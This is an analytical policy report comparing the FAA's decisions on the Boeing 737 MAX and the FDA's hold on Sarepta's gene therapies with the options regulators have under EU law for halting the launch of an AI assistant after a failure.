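The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, has twice had to decide how much to restrict the Boeing 737 MAX after a failure. When one crashed in October 2018, the FAA let the rest keep flying while Boeing delivered more. A second crashed less than five months later. In January 2024, a panel blew out of another MAX in flight. The FAA grounded similar aircraft within hours and cleared them to return within weeks, but it restricted Boeing's production for much longer.

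### One design, many aircraft

When the FAA finds a dangerous fault in an aircraft, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to everyone who operates that model. Section 39.5 of its rules, in eCFR's *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives* (2002), requires that an unsafe condition exist in the product and be "likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design". A directive may require a repair or limit how the aircraft fly rather than ground them, as SKYbrary's *Airworthiness Directive* explains.

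A model's type design is its technical description, which legally includes the drawings and specifications, the materials and processes that determine structural strength, and certain limits that operators must observe (CustomsMobile, *§ 21.31*). Boeing builds every aircraft of a type to the same design, so if a design fault causes one to crash, the others have that fault too. A single crash can therefore justify an order covering the whole fleet, whereas US recall law for cars usually requires a significant number of failures.

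The MAX's fault in 2018 was in its design, but in 2024 the factory left out a bolt that the design includes. After a factory error like this, the FAA has to find out how many other aircraft have the same fault.

### The decision after the Lion Air crash

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Suspicion soon fell on MCAS, software that pushes the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicates that the nose is too high. MCAS relied on one sensor, which was wrong on this flight. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

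On November 7 the FAA issued a directive that required airlines to tell pilots how to recover from such a dive. The directive did not mention MCAS, according to FlightGlobal. Under section 39.5, the FAA could issue it only if it believed that other MAXs probably had the same dangerous condition. The FAA was relying on pilots to handle that condition until Boeing changed the software.

On December 3, FAA staff estimated the risk of flying the MAX without a software fix. They assumed that 4,800 MAXs would eventually fly, over a fleet life of 30 years, and that one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly when MCAS misfired. They also assumed that a crash would kill everyone on board, plus about five bystanders for every 100 people on the aircraft. They projected more than 15 further fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737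 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

The FAA expected a fix by July 2019, and a rough calculation shows why the wait may have seemed tolerable. If 4,800 aircraft each flew for 30 years without a fix, 15 crashes would amount to one per 9,600 aircraft-years. A fleet of about 400 would fly for some 270 aircraft-years in the eight months to July, which implies about a 3% chance of another crash before the fix.

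The 3% estimate assumed that one crew in 100 would fail. If ten in 100 had failed, the chance would have been about 24%. The fleet's record also suggested a higher risk. About 240 MAXs were in service when the Lion Air aircraft crashed, 17 months after the first passenger flight. If deliveries had been steady, the fleet had flown for only about 170 aircraft-years by then. One crash is weak evidence of a crash rate, but the estimate made sense only if that crash had been very bad luck or the directive had made the aircraft dozens of times safer.

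The FAA had little basis for such confidence in pilots. It concluded that 99 crews in 100 could react successfully within 10 seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). In 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to react in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this.

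Officials later gave several reasons for letting the MAX fly. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, told the committee's staff that pilots were part of the system and that the FAA relied on them "to do certain things". Steve Dickson, who became FAA head in August 2019, said at a hearing that the agency had not known the root cause of the crash, but later accepted in written answers that it had known about the faulty sensor and MCAS's role. According to Roll Call (2019), the FAA said it had used the December estimate to validate its directive. Boeing told FlightGlobal that its own analysis agreed with the FAA's. It is unclear how many senior officials had seen the estimate. Bahrami said he did not know its details, and in February 2019 he and his colleagues described the crash to two members of Congress as a "one-off".

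The FAA could have tested its assumption by putting ordinary airline crews in a simulator and making MCAS misfire without warning. By the rule of three, confirming the 1% figure would have taken about 300 crews without a failure. But 30 crews without a failure would have made a failure rate above 10% unlikely, and the FAA could have tested that many in a week or two. If several of the 30 had failed, the FAA would have had strong reason to ground the fleet in December.

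### Three days in March 2019

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off on March 10, 2019, killing all 157 people on board. By March 12, China, Britain, France, Germany, Australia and other countries had grounded the MAX. That evening the FAA said it had found "no basis to order grounding the aircraft".

On the morning of March 13, Boeing showed Bahrami the overlaid flight paths of the two aircraft, and they matched. Searchers had also found a part from the wing flaps that showed the flaps were up, the setting in which MCAS operates. Bahrami told the acting head of the agency that they had to ground the fleet, and the FAA gave the order that afternoon. There were 387 MAXs in service worldwide, 74 of them with US airlines.

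Some FAA engineers had urged a grounding sooner because the crashes looked alike, according to a 2023 review by the Transportation Department's inspector general. One engineer drafted an analysis that put the risk of deaths at 13 times the FAA's standard, but nobody finished it or sent it to managers for review, Airlinerwatch (2023) reports. FLYING's *FAA Overruled Engineers on Boeing 737 Max Grounding, DOT Watchdog Says* presents the delay as a rejection of the engineers' advice, while AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* describes it as a wait for more detailed data.

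No MAX crashed during those three days, but the FAA had set its standard of proof too high. After one crash, it could argue that better-informed pilots would prevent another. The second crash was strong evidence that informing pilots had not worked, even before anyone had matched the flight paths. If the FAA had grounded the MAX immediately and the crashes had turned out to be unrelated, airlines would have lost a few days' use of a small part of their fleets.

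The inspector general recommended that the FAA write down how it makes urgent decisions such as grounding a fleet, and the agency agreed, according to HSToday. A National Academies of Sciences panel had concluded in 2022 that the FAA's method of estimating crash risk needed a substantial overhaul. The FAA declined to discuss the December 2018 estimate with the panel, The Columbian reported.

### What the MAX needed before it could return

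The grounding lasted until November 18, 2020, about 20 months. The FAA and outside reviewers identified seven safety issues that contributed to the crashes, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020). Boeing rewrote the flight-control software to use both of the aircraft's flight computers at once, and the FAA tested how it behaved when parts failed. Airlines had to install the new software, check the sensors and fly each aircraft without passengers before returning it to service. Pilots had to train in a simulator, although Boeing had proposed in early 2019 that they only read about MCAS.

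The inspections also uncovered faults unrelated to MCAS. Bundles of electrical wires ran too close together in about a dozen places, where a short circuit could have made pilots lose control of the tail. Boeing asked to leave the wires as they were, and the FAA refused. Workers also found rags and tools inside the fuel tanks of some new aircraft awaiting delivery. If the condition for ending the grounding had covered only MCAS, the MAX could have returned sooner with these faults still in place.

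The Senate Commerce Committee found that, even during this long review, Boeing improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how fast pilots react to an MCAS failure. The FAA had misjudged pilots' reactions in 2018, so it had particular reason to keep the manufacturer away from those tests.

### The door plug and the cap on production

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight, but the plane landed safely. It was missing four key bolts, according to Reuters' *Boeing wins FAA approval to hike 737 MAX production* (2025).

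The FAA grounded 171 MAX 9s and left other versions of the MAX flying. On January 24, after studying data from 40 inspections, it approved a procedure for returning each aircraft to service. Mechanics had to inspect the bolts, guide tracks and fittings, retighten fasteners and repair any damage. Boeing did not have to redesign anything. The FAA (2024) explained that the original design was safe, so an aircraft that matched it could fly.

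A check of the plugs could not show what else the factory had got wrong. On the same day, the FAA told Boeing that it would not approve faster MAX production or new assembly lines "until we are satisfied" that Boeing had resolved its quality problems. The cap of 38 aircraft a month let Boeing keep building, but the FAA added inspectors at the factories and itself issued the final safety certificate for every new MAX.

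The FAA also gave Boeing 90 days to write a plan. In May 2024 the company promised clearer work instructions, better training, closer checks on suppliers and more internal audits. The FAA (2024) said its senior officials would review Boeing's quality figures every week and its overall progress every month. By then, an FAA audit had found violations in how Boeing stored parts and controlled its manufacturing. But neither announcement gave a defect rate or any other number that Boeing had to reach before it could build more.

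The cap probably restricted Boeing very little at first. Output in 2024 was well below 38 a month because of the investigations and a strike that stopped work for almost eight weeks, according to Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*. Boeing reached the limit only in the second quarter of 2025. The FAA raised it to 42 that October, after what Yamat and Funk (2025) describe as extensive reviews of the production lines. In May 2026 it approved 47 a month, according to Catchpole and Shepardson's *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (2026).

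Boeing aims to build 52 MAXs a month in 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*, but by September it was still having trouble holding a steady 47. Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* attributes this to a shortage of finished wings, not to the regulator. In November the FAA added the 737 to the production certificate for Boeing's factory in Everett, Washington, where the company has built a new assembly line. Boeing must still pass the last stages of an FAA audit before it can deliver aircraft from that line or speed up production, according to Johnsson and Ostrower's *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (2026).

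The FAA used a clearer test to decide whether Boeing could again issue the final safety certificates for its own aircraft. It had withdrawn this power for the MAX in 2019. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some aircraft in alternate weeks. After eight months the FAA (2026) found that the two sets of inspections produced comparable results, and it returned the power in full on July 20, 2026. Both sets of inspectors could have missed the same faults, but the trial gave the FAA better evidence than a promise. An AI company could run a similar trial by having its own staff and outside testers take turns reviewing new versions.

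New models of the MAX went through separate approvals. The FAA approved the smaller MAX 7 in August 2026, after almost a decade of review, and required changes to its flight-control software, crew alerts and engine anti-ice system (FAA statement of August 3). It approved the larger MAX 10 in October, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). These approvals resemble a decision about putting an assistant in a car more than the monthly cap does, because each new model shares much of its design with the old one but needs its own tests.

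### Stopping what is in use and stopping growth

| Decision | Aircraft already in service | New aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | All keep flying, with a warning to pilots | Boeing delivers nearly 150 by March |
| March 2019 | All stop | Deliveries stop, and hundreds of finished aircraft wait in storage |
| January 2024 | 171 MAX 9s stop until they pass inspection | Boeing may build up to 38 a month |

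After the Lion Air crash, the FAA could have let the existing fleet keep flying but stopped Boeing from delivering more aircraft with the same software. Airlines would not have had to cancel any flights. The aircraft that crashed in Ethiopia had been delivered in November 2018, so a halt on deliveries would have kept it out of service.

But that was partly chance. Stopping deliveries would have kept the fleet at about 240 aircraft instead of letting it grow to 387, and would have reduced the total flying between the two crashes by only about a quarter. The other three-quarters of the risk came from aircraft airlines already had. For a serious design fault, stopping growth is therefore a useful minimum, but it cannot replace a grounding.

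In 2024 a limit on growth suited the fault better. Inspectors could find and replace missing bolts in the existing aircraft, but the factory that had left them out might make other mistakes if it built planes faster. The FAA was right to end the grounding long before it eased the cap, because mechanics could check a door plug in hours but Boeing needed months to show that its factory had improved.

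### Where the comparison with an assistant fails

The FAA knows which aircraft share a type design, because manufacturers must document the design and get approval to change it. AI assistants have no equivalent system, so after an incident the maker may have to work out which products share the suspect part. The maker could save time by keeping a record of every part used in each product and the date of every change.

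A production cap also makes less sense for software. A factory can leave a bolt out of any new aircraft, but copies of a model are identical, so adding users does not add faults, though it gives an existing fault more chances to do harm. Software can also spread much faster. Boeing needed more than four months to enlarge the MAX fleet by about 60%, while a company can give millions of new people access to an assistant in a day. Holding back a launch can therefore prevent a much larger share of the harm than a halt on aircraft deliveries would have in 2018.

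An assistant's failures are also usually less serious than an aircraft's. A 3% chance of a crash that kills nearly 200 people is a strong reason to ground a fleet, but the same chance of an offensive reply is no reason to withdraw an assistant. The aviation standard fits better when an assistant helps choose military targets or controls machinery.

The FAA relied on licensed pilots who practise for emergencies, and that safeguard failed. The people who approve the actions of OpenAI's Dots have no such training, so an assistant is the harder case in this respect. Before a company relies on people to catch an assistant's mistakes, it should plant some in a trial with ordinary users and count how many they miss.

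## Sarepta, 2025: deaths in one gene therapy and a hold on others

In July 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) acted against a whole family of gene therapies after three patients had died. Two had received one treatment and the third a different one, both made by Sarepta Therapeutics of Cambridge, Massachusetts. Both treatments used the same engineered virus, and six weeks before the FDA acted, Sarepta had won official recognition for the virus's good record. Unlike Boeing aircraft of one type, which share a whole design, the treatments shared only this one important part, as an assistant's products may share only a model.

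### One virus in several treatments

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is an inherited disease that mostly affects boys. Their muscles lack dystrophin, a protein that keeps muscle cells intact, so the muscles weaken and the boys eventually lose the ability to walk. A gene therapy gives the cells a working gene. To deliver it, the maker replaces a virus's own genes with the new gene, which leaves the virus able to enter cells but not to multiply. After a single infusion, the virus travels through the blood to the muscles, where cells begin to make the missing protein.

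Elevidys, Sarepta's treatment for Duchenne, uses a carrier virus called AAVrh74. The dystrophin gene is too long to fit inside, so Elevidys delivers a gene for a shortened protein, about a third of the normal size. Sarepta used the same carrier in experimental treatments for limb-girdle muscular dystrophies, a group of diseases that weaken the muscles around the hips and shoulders. Two of those treatments, SRP-9003 and SRP-9004, each deliver a different gene.

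The virus that carries the gene can also cause harm. Researchers think immune reactions against the virus are a major reason such infusions can damage the liver, according to Muscular Dystrophy News' *Sarepta voluntarily halts Elevidys shipments in US after FDA request*. Such harm could occur whichever gene the virus delivers.

### Official credit for a shared part

A platform technology designation lets a drug company reuse evidence about a shared part when it seeks approval for its next product. The FDA's draft guidance, *Platform Technology Designation Program for Drug Development* (2024), lists three legal conditions. An approved drug must already use the part. Early evidence must show that more than one drug could use it without harm to quality, manufacturing or safety. Reusing the evidence must be likely to save a good deal of work.

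A company with the designation may be able to skip some laboratory and animal safety tests, or rely on earlier shelf-life results. It does not get automatic approval or an earlier place in the review queue. The FDA can revoke the designation at any time if the part no longer meets the conditions.

The guide also tells applicants to summarise the evidence from all their products that use the part, whatever their stage of development. A company therefore cannot present its successful drug and leave out a trial that went badly.

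According to BioSpace's *Sarepta Wins FDA’s Platform Technology Designation*, Sarepta announced on June 4, 2025, that the carrier in SRP-9003 had received the FDA's platform technology designation, the first publicly documented. Louise Rodino-Klapac, the company's head of research, said in Sarepta's *U.S. FDA Grants Platform Technology Designation to the Viral Vector* (2025) that the decision reinforced the consistency of its data on the carrier "in multiple clinical programs".

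### Three deaths and the FDA's response

Acute liver failure had killed two young Elevidys patients earlier in 2025, neither of whom could walk. When the second one died, Sarepta stopped supplying the drug for patients who cannot walk but kept shipping it for those who can, according to Muscular Dystrophy News' *Elevidys shipments for ambulatory DMD patients to resume*.

On July 16 Sarepta announced a restructuring that stopped most of its limb-girdle work, but it did not mention that an adult in the SRP-9004 trial had also died of acute liver failure. The trade publication BioCentury reported the death the next day. Sarepta's chief executive, Doug Ingram, told investors that the company had left out the death because it was "neither material nor central to the topics at hand", according to BioSpace's *Lack of Transparency Tarnishes Sarepta’s Sheen as Patient Deaths Trigger FDA Battle*. Sarepta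 said it had reported the case to the FDA on time, the patient group Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy told families (PPMD, 2025). Ingram also said the company had decided to drop SRP-9004 for reasons unrelated to the death (transcript reposted by Awesome Capital, 2025).

On the evening of July 18 the FDA announced a clinical hold on Sarepta's limb-girdle trials, which barred the company from treating anyone in them until the agency agreed. It also revoked the carrier's platform designation and asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys, including those for patients who could walk.

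The FDA justified the hold by saying that participants "are or would be exposed to an unreasonable and significant risk". It revoked the designation because, after the deaths, the evidence no longer showed that several drugs could use the carrier safely. The agency also told Sarepta it should restrict Elevidys to patients who can walk.

The hold kept few patients from treatment. It covered four treatments, but Sarepta had paused three of them two days earlier, according to TipRanks' *Sarepta LGMD gene therapy trials placed on clinical hold by FDA*. Dosing in the main trial of the fourth, SRP-9003, had finished in 2024. The hold did, however, obstruct Sarepta's plan to seek approval for SRP-9003.

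Sarepta refused the request about Elevidys, which would have stopped treatment immediately. The company said it had seen no new or changed safety signals in patients who could walk. It also argued that SRP-9004 was a distinct product, with a different dose and manufacturing process. WBUR's *Cambridge-based gene therapy maker Sarepta tells FDA it won't halt shipments* (2025) called the refusal highly unusual.

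Sarepta's refusal lasted three days. On July 21 it agreed to suspend all US shipments by the end of the next day, partly to preserve its working relationship with the FDA, BioSpace's *Sarepta Concedes to FDA Request, Suspends US Shipments of Elevidys* reports. By then some hospitals, including Children's Hospital Los Angeles, had stopped giving the drug and cancelled infusions, according to Particle.news' *Sarepta Temporarily Halts Elevidys Shipments Under FDA Request*. As with Mattel's delayed toy, customers could stop using the product themselves.

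The FDA then disclosed that it was investigating the June 7 death of another Elevidys patient, an eight-year-old boy. His death could have undermined Sarepta's argument, because most boys with Duchenne can still walk at eight. But the FDA and the health authorities in Brazil, where he died, concluded that the treatment had not caused it. The full stop lasted about a week, and by July 30 Sarepta was again shipping Elevidys for patients who could walk, on the FDA's recommendation, according to AABB's *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation* (2025).

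### The numbers behind separating the patients

According to Sarepta's letter to families, *Duchenne Community Letter January 2026* (Erler, 2026), doctors had given Elevidys to more than 1,200 people by January 2026, of whom more than 1,050 could walk. Two deaths among the roughly 150 who could not walk is a rate of about 1.3%, although with so few cases the true risk could be from about 0.2% to 5%. There were no such deaths among the 1,050 who could walk, so by the rule of three their risk is below about 0.3%.

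If everyone had faced the same risk, the chance of both deaths occurring among the 150 would have been 150/1,200 × 149/1,199, or about 1.6%. The difference between the groups is unlikely to be luck. The evidence was somewhat weaker in July 2025, because Sarepta had treated fewer people by then and some had only recently had their infusions.

The FDA had already approved Elevidys on different terms for patients who can walk and those who can't, so Sarepta did not invent this distinction to explain the deaths. That matters because a company that looks for a dividing line after a failure can usually find one, since any two patients have something in common that most others lack. There was also a plausible mechanism: patients who can no longer walk tend to be older and heavier, and because the dose depends on body weight, they receive more of the virus.

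The third death fits the same pattern. The SRP-9004 trial had only four participants, according to SCGE's *Gene Therapy Trial Report*. Sarepta's *SRP-9004-102 Plain Language Study Summary* (2026) indicates that three of them could walk, and the patient who died could not. With those four people added to the calculation, the chance that all three deaths would occur among people unable to walk falls to about 0.2%.

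This death therefore supported Sarepta's claim that patients who could walk faced a much lower risk, but weakened its claim that SRP-9004 had little to do with Elevidys. Although the two products used different genes, doses and manufacturing processes, a patient of the same kind died in the same way after each. The risk seems to have depended more on the type of patient than on the product. An AI company could make the same mistake by comparing the assistant in its feed with the one in its car when it should be comparing, say, children with adults in both.

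| Treatment and patients | Deaths from liver failure | What stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevidys, patients who can walk | None reported among more than 1,050 | All US shipments, for about a week | Shipments resumed in July 2025 |
| Elevidys, patients who cannot walk | 2 among roughly 150 | Shipments, from the second death onwards | The FDA removed this use from the label in November 2025 |
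| SRP-9004 | 1 among 4 | The trial | Sarepta ended the trial |
| SRP-9003 | None of the three | Further trials and the route to approval | The hold was still in place in October 2025 |

On these numbers Sarepta had a good case for continuing to treat patients who could walk, but it was wrong to refuse a short pause. The FDA had just linked a death involving a second product to the same carrier, and it needed time to check whether any patient who could walk had come close to liver failure. Sarepta had also kept the third death from the public two days earlier, so it was in a poor position to ask others to trust its reading of the data.

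### What the delay cost patients

Delaying the launch of an assistant in a car mostly inconveniences its future users, but waiting is dangerous for a boy with Duchenne because the disease keeps destroying muscle. A boy who was about to lose the ability to walk might lose it while shipments were suspended, move into the group that the FDA wanted to exclude, and never receive the drug. His family could fairly object that nobody like him had died of liver failure, and that the agency was making him wait because of what had happened to other kinds of patients.

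Later results strengthened this objection. In January 2026 Sarepta reported that boys in its main trial, aged four to seven when treated, still did significantly better on several movement tests three years later (PPMD, *Sarepta Shares Topline Three-Year EMBARK Data for ELEVIDYS in Ambulatory Duchenne Patients*, 2026). If the drug does slow the disease that much, a long interruption would have caused some boys to lose abilities permanently.

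In July 2025, however, the FDA did not have those results. The same trial had missed its main goal after one year, according to Clinical Trials Arena, so the benefit was still in dispute. Doctors also cannot remove the virus from a patient after an infusion, whereas a company can restore an earlier version of an assistant. A family that waits a week can still choose the treatment afterwards. For most boys who could walk, it was worth waiting a week to find out whether the danger extended to them. For the few who were about to lose that ability, the FDA could have let hospitals go ahead case by case, with close monitoring of the liver.

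Patients who could not walk have waited far longer. Some families might reasonably accept a 1.3% risk of death in the hope of slowing a fatal disease. But they would have had little idea how much the drug would help, because the FDA had given Elevidys only accelerated approval for this group, based on an early sign that it was likely to help, and Sarepta had yet to prove that it did. A trial was a better way to offer them the drug than open sale, because it could add protection for the liver and show whether the treatment worked.

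### The label change and the long way back

In November 2025 the FDA approved a new label that limits Elevidys to patients who can walk. Sarepta had said the change would come with a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, about liver damage, according to Fierce Biotech's *Sarepta pushes for full approval of Duchenne drugs*. The same month, the agency allowed a new study of about 25 patients who cannot walk. Along with Elevidys, they receive sirolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, to protect the liver (Sarepta, 2026).

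The study is in effect a condition for restarting, but it is too small to show directly that sirolimus prevents deaths. If the risk of death without sirolimus is 1.3%, a group of 25 patients would have about a 71% chance of no deaths even if the drug did nothing. Even if no one died, the true risk could still plausibly be as high as about 11%. Investigators will therefore have to rely on milder, more common signs of liver injury. A company testing a repaired AI assistant has the same difficulty with rare failures and can also learn more by counting near misses.

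Sarepta originally planned to finish collecting the main data in the second half of 2026, but in August 2026 it said it expected to enrol the last patients by the end of the year and to have 12-week results from the whole group in the first quarter of 2027 (Sarepta, 2026). By then, patients who cannot walk will have gone without the drug for more than a year and a half.

On August 4, 2026, the FDA (2026) also approved a label change that names an authorised blood test for antibodies against AAVrh74, the shared carrier, so that doctors can select patients with low levels. This safeguard is more precise than excluding a whole group because it examines how each patient may react to the carrier.

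Elevidys brought in $98.1 million in the second quarter of 2026, and Sarepta blamed lower sales mainly on the loss of patients who cannot walk, whom the narrower label excludes. By the time it named a new chief executive in July, the company had lost most of its market value over two years (Fidler, 2026, *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO*). The limb-girdle hold was still in force in October 2025, when Rodino-Klapac gave no details of how Sarepta would argue for lifting it (BioSpace, *Sarepta’s Not Done With Gene Therapy Yet*). Sarepta's highlights for the second quarter of 2026 included no limb-girdle treatment.

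### Credit and blame for the same part

In June 2025 Sarepta cited the carrier's record across several programmes as a reason to trust the next product. In July, after a death in one of those programmes, it stressed the differences between the products. Both statements could be true. The designation concerned SRP-9003, which may have more in common with Elevidys than SRP-9004 does. But a company that uses a shared part's good record to support a new product may also have to count bad results against that product, unless it can say which difference matters and why.

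Evidence of safety should be held to the same standard as evidence of harm. If a different dose makes a death in one trial irrelevant to another product, it also makes that trial's healthy patients less relevant. A good record with one kind of patient is also weak evidence of safety for another. A thousand people who could walk had received Elevidys without fatal liver failure, but patients who could not walk still died of it.

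Suppose the company that runs the assistant in a public feed wins its government agency contract by citing 100 million harmless conversations. If the assistant then praises a murderer in the feed, the company cannot dismiss the incident just by saying the office version is a separate product. It could show that the fault came from an instruction that only the feed uses. But if it says the two versions differ too much for the incident to count, the agency should ask why the 100 million conversations counted as evidence for the office version.

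The FDA's revocation also suggests a response milder than a halt. The revocation did not ban the carrier, and the guide lets companies without a designation reuse their own earlier data where the science justifies it. Sarepta lost a shortcut and had to make its case again for each product. The agency buying the assistant could likewise stop accepting the feed's test results in place of its own tests, and launch the office version once it had passed a full set of them.

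## Who can order a halt under present law

The FDA could hold up Sarepta's next products because a drug company needs the agency's permission to test a new drug on patients or sell it. Neither the EU nor the United States requires such permission to put an ordinary AI assistant in a car or an office suite, so an official who wants to stop the launch must find a law that the company has broken or is about to break. Most of these laws cover products that people already use. A few cover the trained model, and fewer still apply before a launch.

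### A check before launch on the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and search engines. Its strictest rules apply to services that at least 10% of the EU's population visit each month, and the European Commission enforces those rules itself (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). X is one of these services.

Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022) requires providers of very large online platforms and search engines to assess their "systemic risks" every year, including the spread of illegal content and harm to children, elections or public health. They must also do this "prior to deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks, and must then reduce the risks they find.

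This requirement is the closest EU law comes to a rule about expansions, but the company writes the assessment itself and does not need the Commission's approval to proceed. The assessment also covers only the platform, because it must be "specific to their services" (Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). X had to consider what Grok might do on X but not in a Tesla.

The European Commission is investigating whether X wrote and submitted a separate risk report on Grok's functions before adding them to the network. It is also examining X's announced switch to a Grok-based system for recommending posts, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*. The Commission can therefore investigate an expansion that a platform has announced but not yet made.

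It is less clear which services count as part of the platform. Vergnolle identifies three variants of Grok and argues that it is either part of X's own service or a "related system" under Article 34. She wants the Commission to define that term so that platforms cannot choose which services to leave out. A broad definition might cover the standalone Grok app, but it would be hard to extend to a car made by another company.

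The Commission has used this rule before to stop a feature. In April 2024 it opened a case against TikTok, which had not submitted a risk assessment before launching an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission threatened an interim order, an emergency measure for cases where users face serious harm. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later, and in August it agreed to withdraw them from the EU permanently.

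A full case takes much longer. Cook and Chan report that the first fine under the Act, also against X, followed a two-year investigation. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, and the Commission can order changes to a service. It can have a whole platform blocked only in extreme cases, essentially when the company refuses to remove illegal content, and only with a court's involvement.

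Peers notes that the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026. Four months after receiving notice, OpenAI will take on extra duties, including assessing major new features of ChatGPT before launching them. OpenAI opened Dots to more users in Europe on December 2, at about the time those duties were due to begin. It is unclear whether the Commission regards Dots as part of the search engine.

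### Correcting or withdrawing a high-risk system

Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These are systems for sensitive uses, such as choosing job applicants, and safety components of products that EU law already regulates. An assistant for general conversation is usually neither, and behaving badly does not change its classification.

Under Article 20, a company with reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, even if no official orders it to. The company must also tell its distributors and business customers and, if the system is dangerous, immediately investigate the cause, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 20 AI Act Corrective actions and duty of information*. The duty applies to each system separately, but a shared fault could trigger it for several. If a company builds a recruitment tool and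 an exam-marking tool on the same model, a fault in the first may give it reason to suspect the second.

Article 20 does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for regulated products. The regulation cites the lack of technical standards as one reason. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, objects that the delay leaves people without important safeguards for longer. Systems already on the market by those dates will mostly be exempt until their makers significantly change the design. Replacing the underlying model would probably count, but the amendment does not specify which updates do.

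Even then, Article 20 will not cover cars, because the Act leaves them almost entirely to EU vehicle law. The amendment also narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to exclude systems used only for convenience or user assistance, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. An assistant that chats and plays music will probably fall outside the definition, while one that can affect the brakes will not.

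The amendment did strengthen enforcement. It gave the Commission's AI Office sole charge of most assistants whose maker also developed the underlying model, and of any AI system built into one of the largest platforms. The AI Office therefore oversees both Grok's app and Grok on X. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that national authorities remain in charge of systems related to cars and other regulated products. The officials who investigate a failure of Grok on X will therefore not be the ones responsible for it in a car.

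The AI Office can order a company to correct or withdraw a system, or to keep it off the market until it meets set conditions. But the office must first find a breach, and few of the Act's duties apply to a general assistant. The main ones are the Act's bans and a rule, in force since August 2026, that chatbots must tell people they are dealing with AI. The process can also be slow, because the office has up to four months to say whether it will act on a national authority's request.

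### Restricting the model itself

Article 93 applies directly to the shared layer. It lets the Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose model to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model", according to the European Commission's *Article 93*. This is worded as a request, but the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing.

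The Commission may also ask for specific safeguards, but only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The AI Act defines this as a risk that comes from a highly capable model and can spread "at scale across the value chain", according to Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*. That definition describes a common-cause failure fairly well. Oddly, the clause on withdrawal does not repeat the evaluation condition and requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate.

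Withdrawing a model because of offensive posts would be excessive, since it would shut down every product that depends on it. The term "restrict" could be more useful, because it might let the Commission ask a developer not to supply the model to new products until it had passed certain tests, while existing products carried on. That would be a full halt on launches in new products, but no court has ruled on whether "restrict" covers such a request.

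The Commission has probably not used Article 93 yet. It began enforcing the rules on general-purpose models only on August 2, 2026, and its public actions over Grok and "nudification" apps have relied on the Digital Services Act.

### The ban on "nudification" apps

Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexual activity, without explicit consent. It also bans systems that make child sexual abuse material. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, added these bans in 2026. The Commission had not proposed them in November 2025. The additions followed the outrage over Grok, which Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) describes.

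A company breaks the ban if it offers a system for this purpose. It also breaks the ban if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images without significant technical changes, and the company lacks adequate safeguards to prevent this and to correct reported misuse. A public failure therefore matters legally, because the company can then hardly claim that the next one was unforeseeable.

The ban covers launches as well as existing products and applies to each system separately. If xAI had released Imagine 1.0 in the EU under this rule, the app would have needed adequate safeguards on the first day, and a filter that worked only on X would not have made it lawful. The amendment still allows developers to build models that can produce such images.

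The amendment's ban would also not have covered most of the bikini pictures on X in January, because it excludes pictures of partly dressed adults that do not reveal intimate parts. It would have covered the realistic nudity that AI Forensics obtained from Grok's website.

Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and victims can complain to the authorities or go to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites a day later. One day is too soon to judge the ban, but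 it depends on enforcement to have any effect.

### Which failures a company must report

An authority cannot order a halt over a failure it does not know about, so it depends largely on companies to report failures in cars and offices.

| Law | Who must report | What counts | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Makers of high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws on fundamental rights | 15 days. 10 days for a death, 2 for widespread breaches or disrupted infrastructure | Little effect until the high-risk rules apply |
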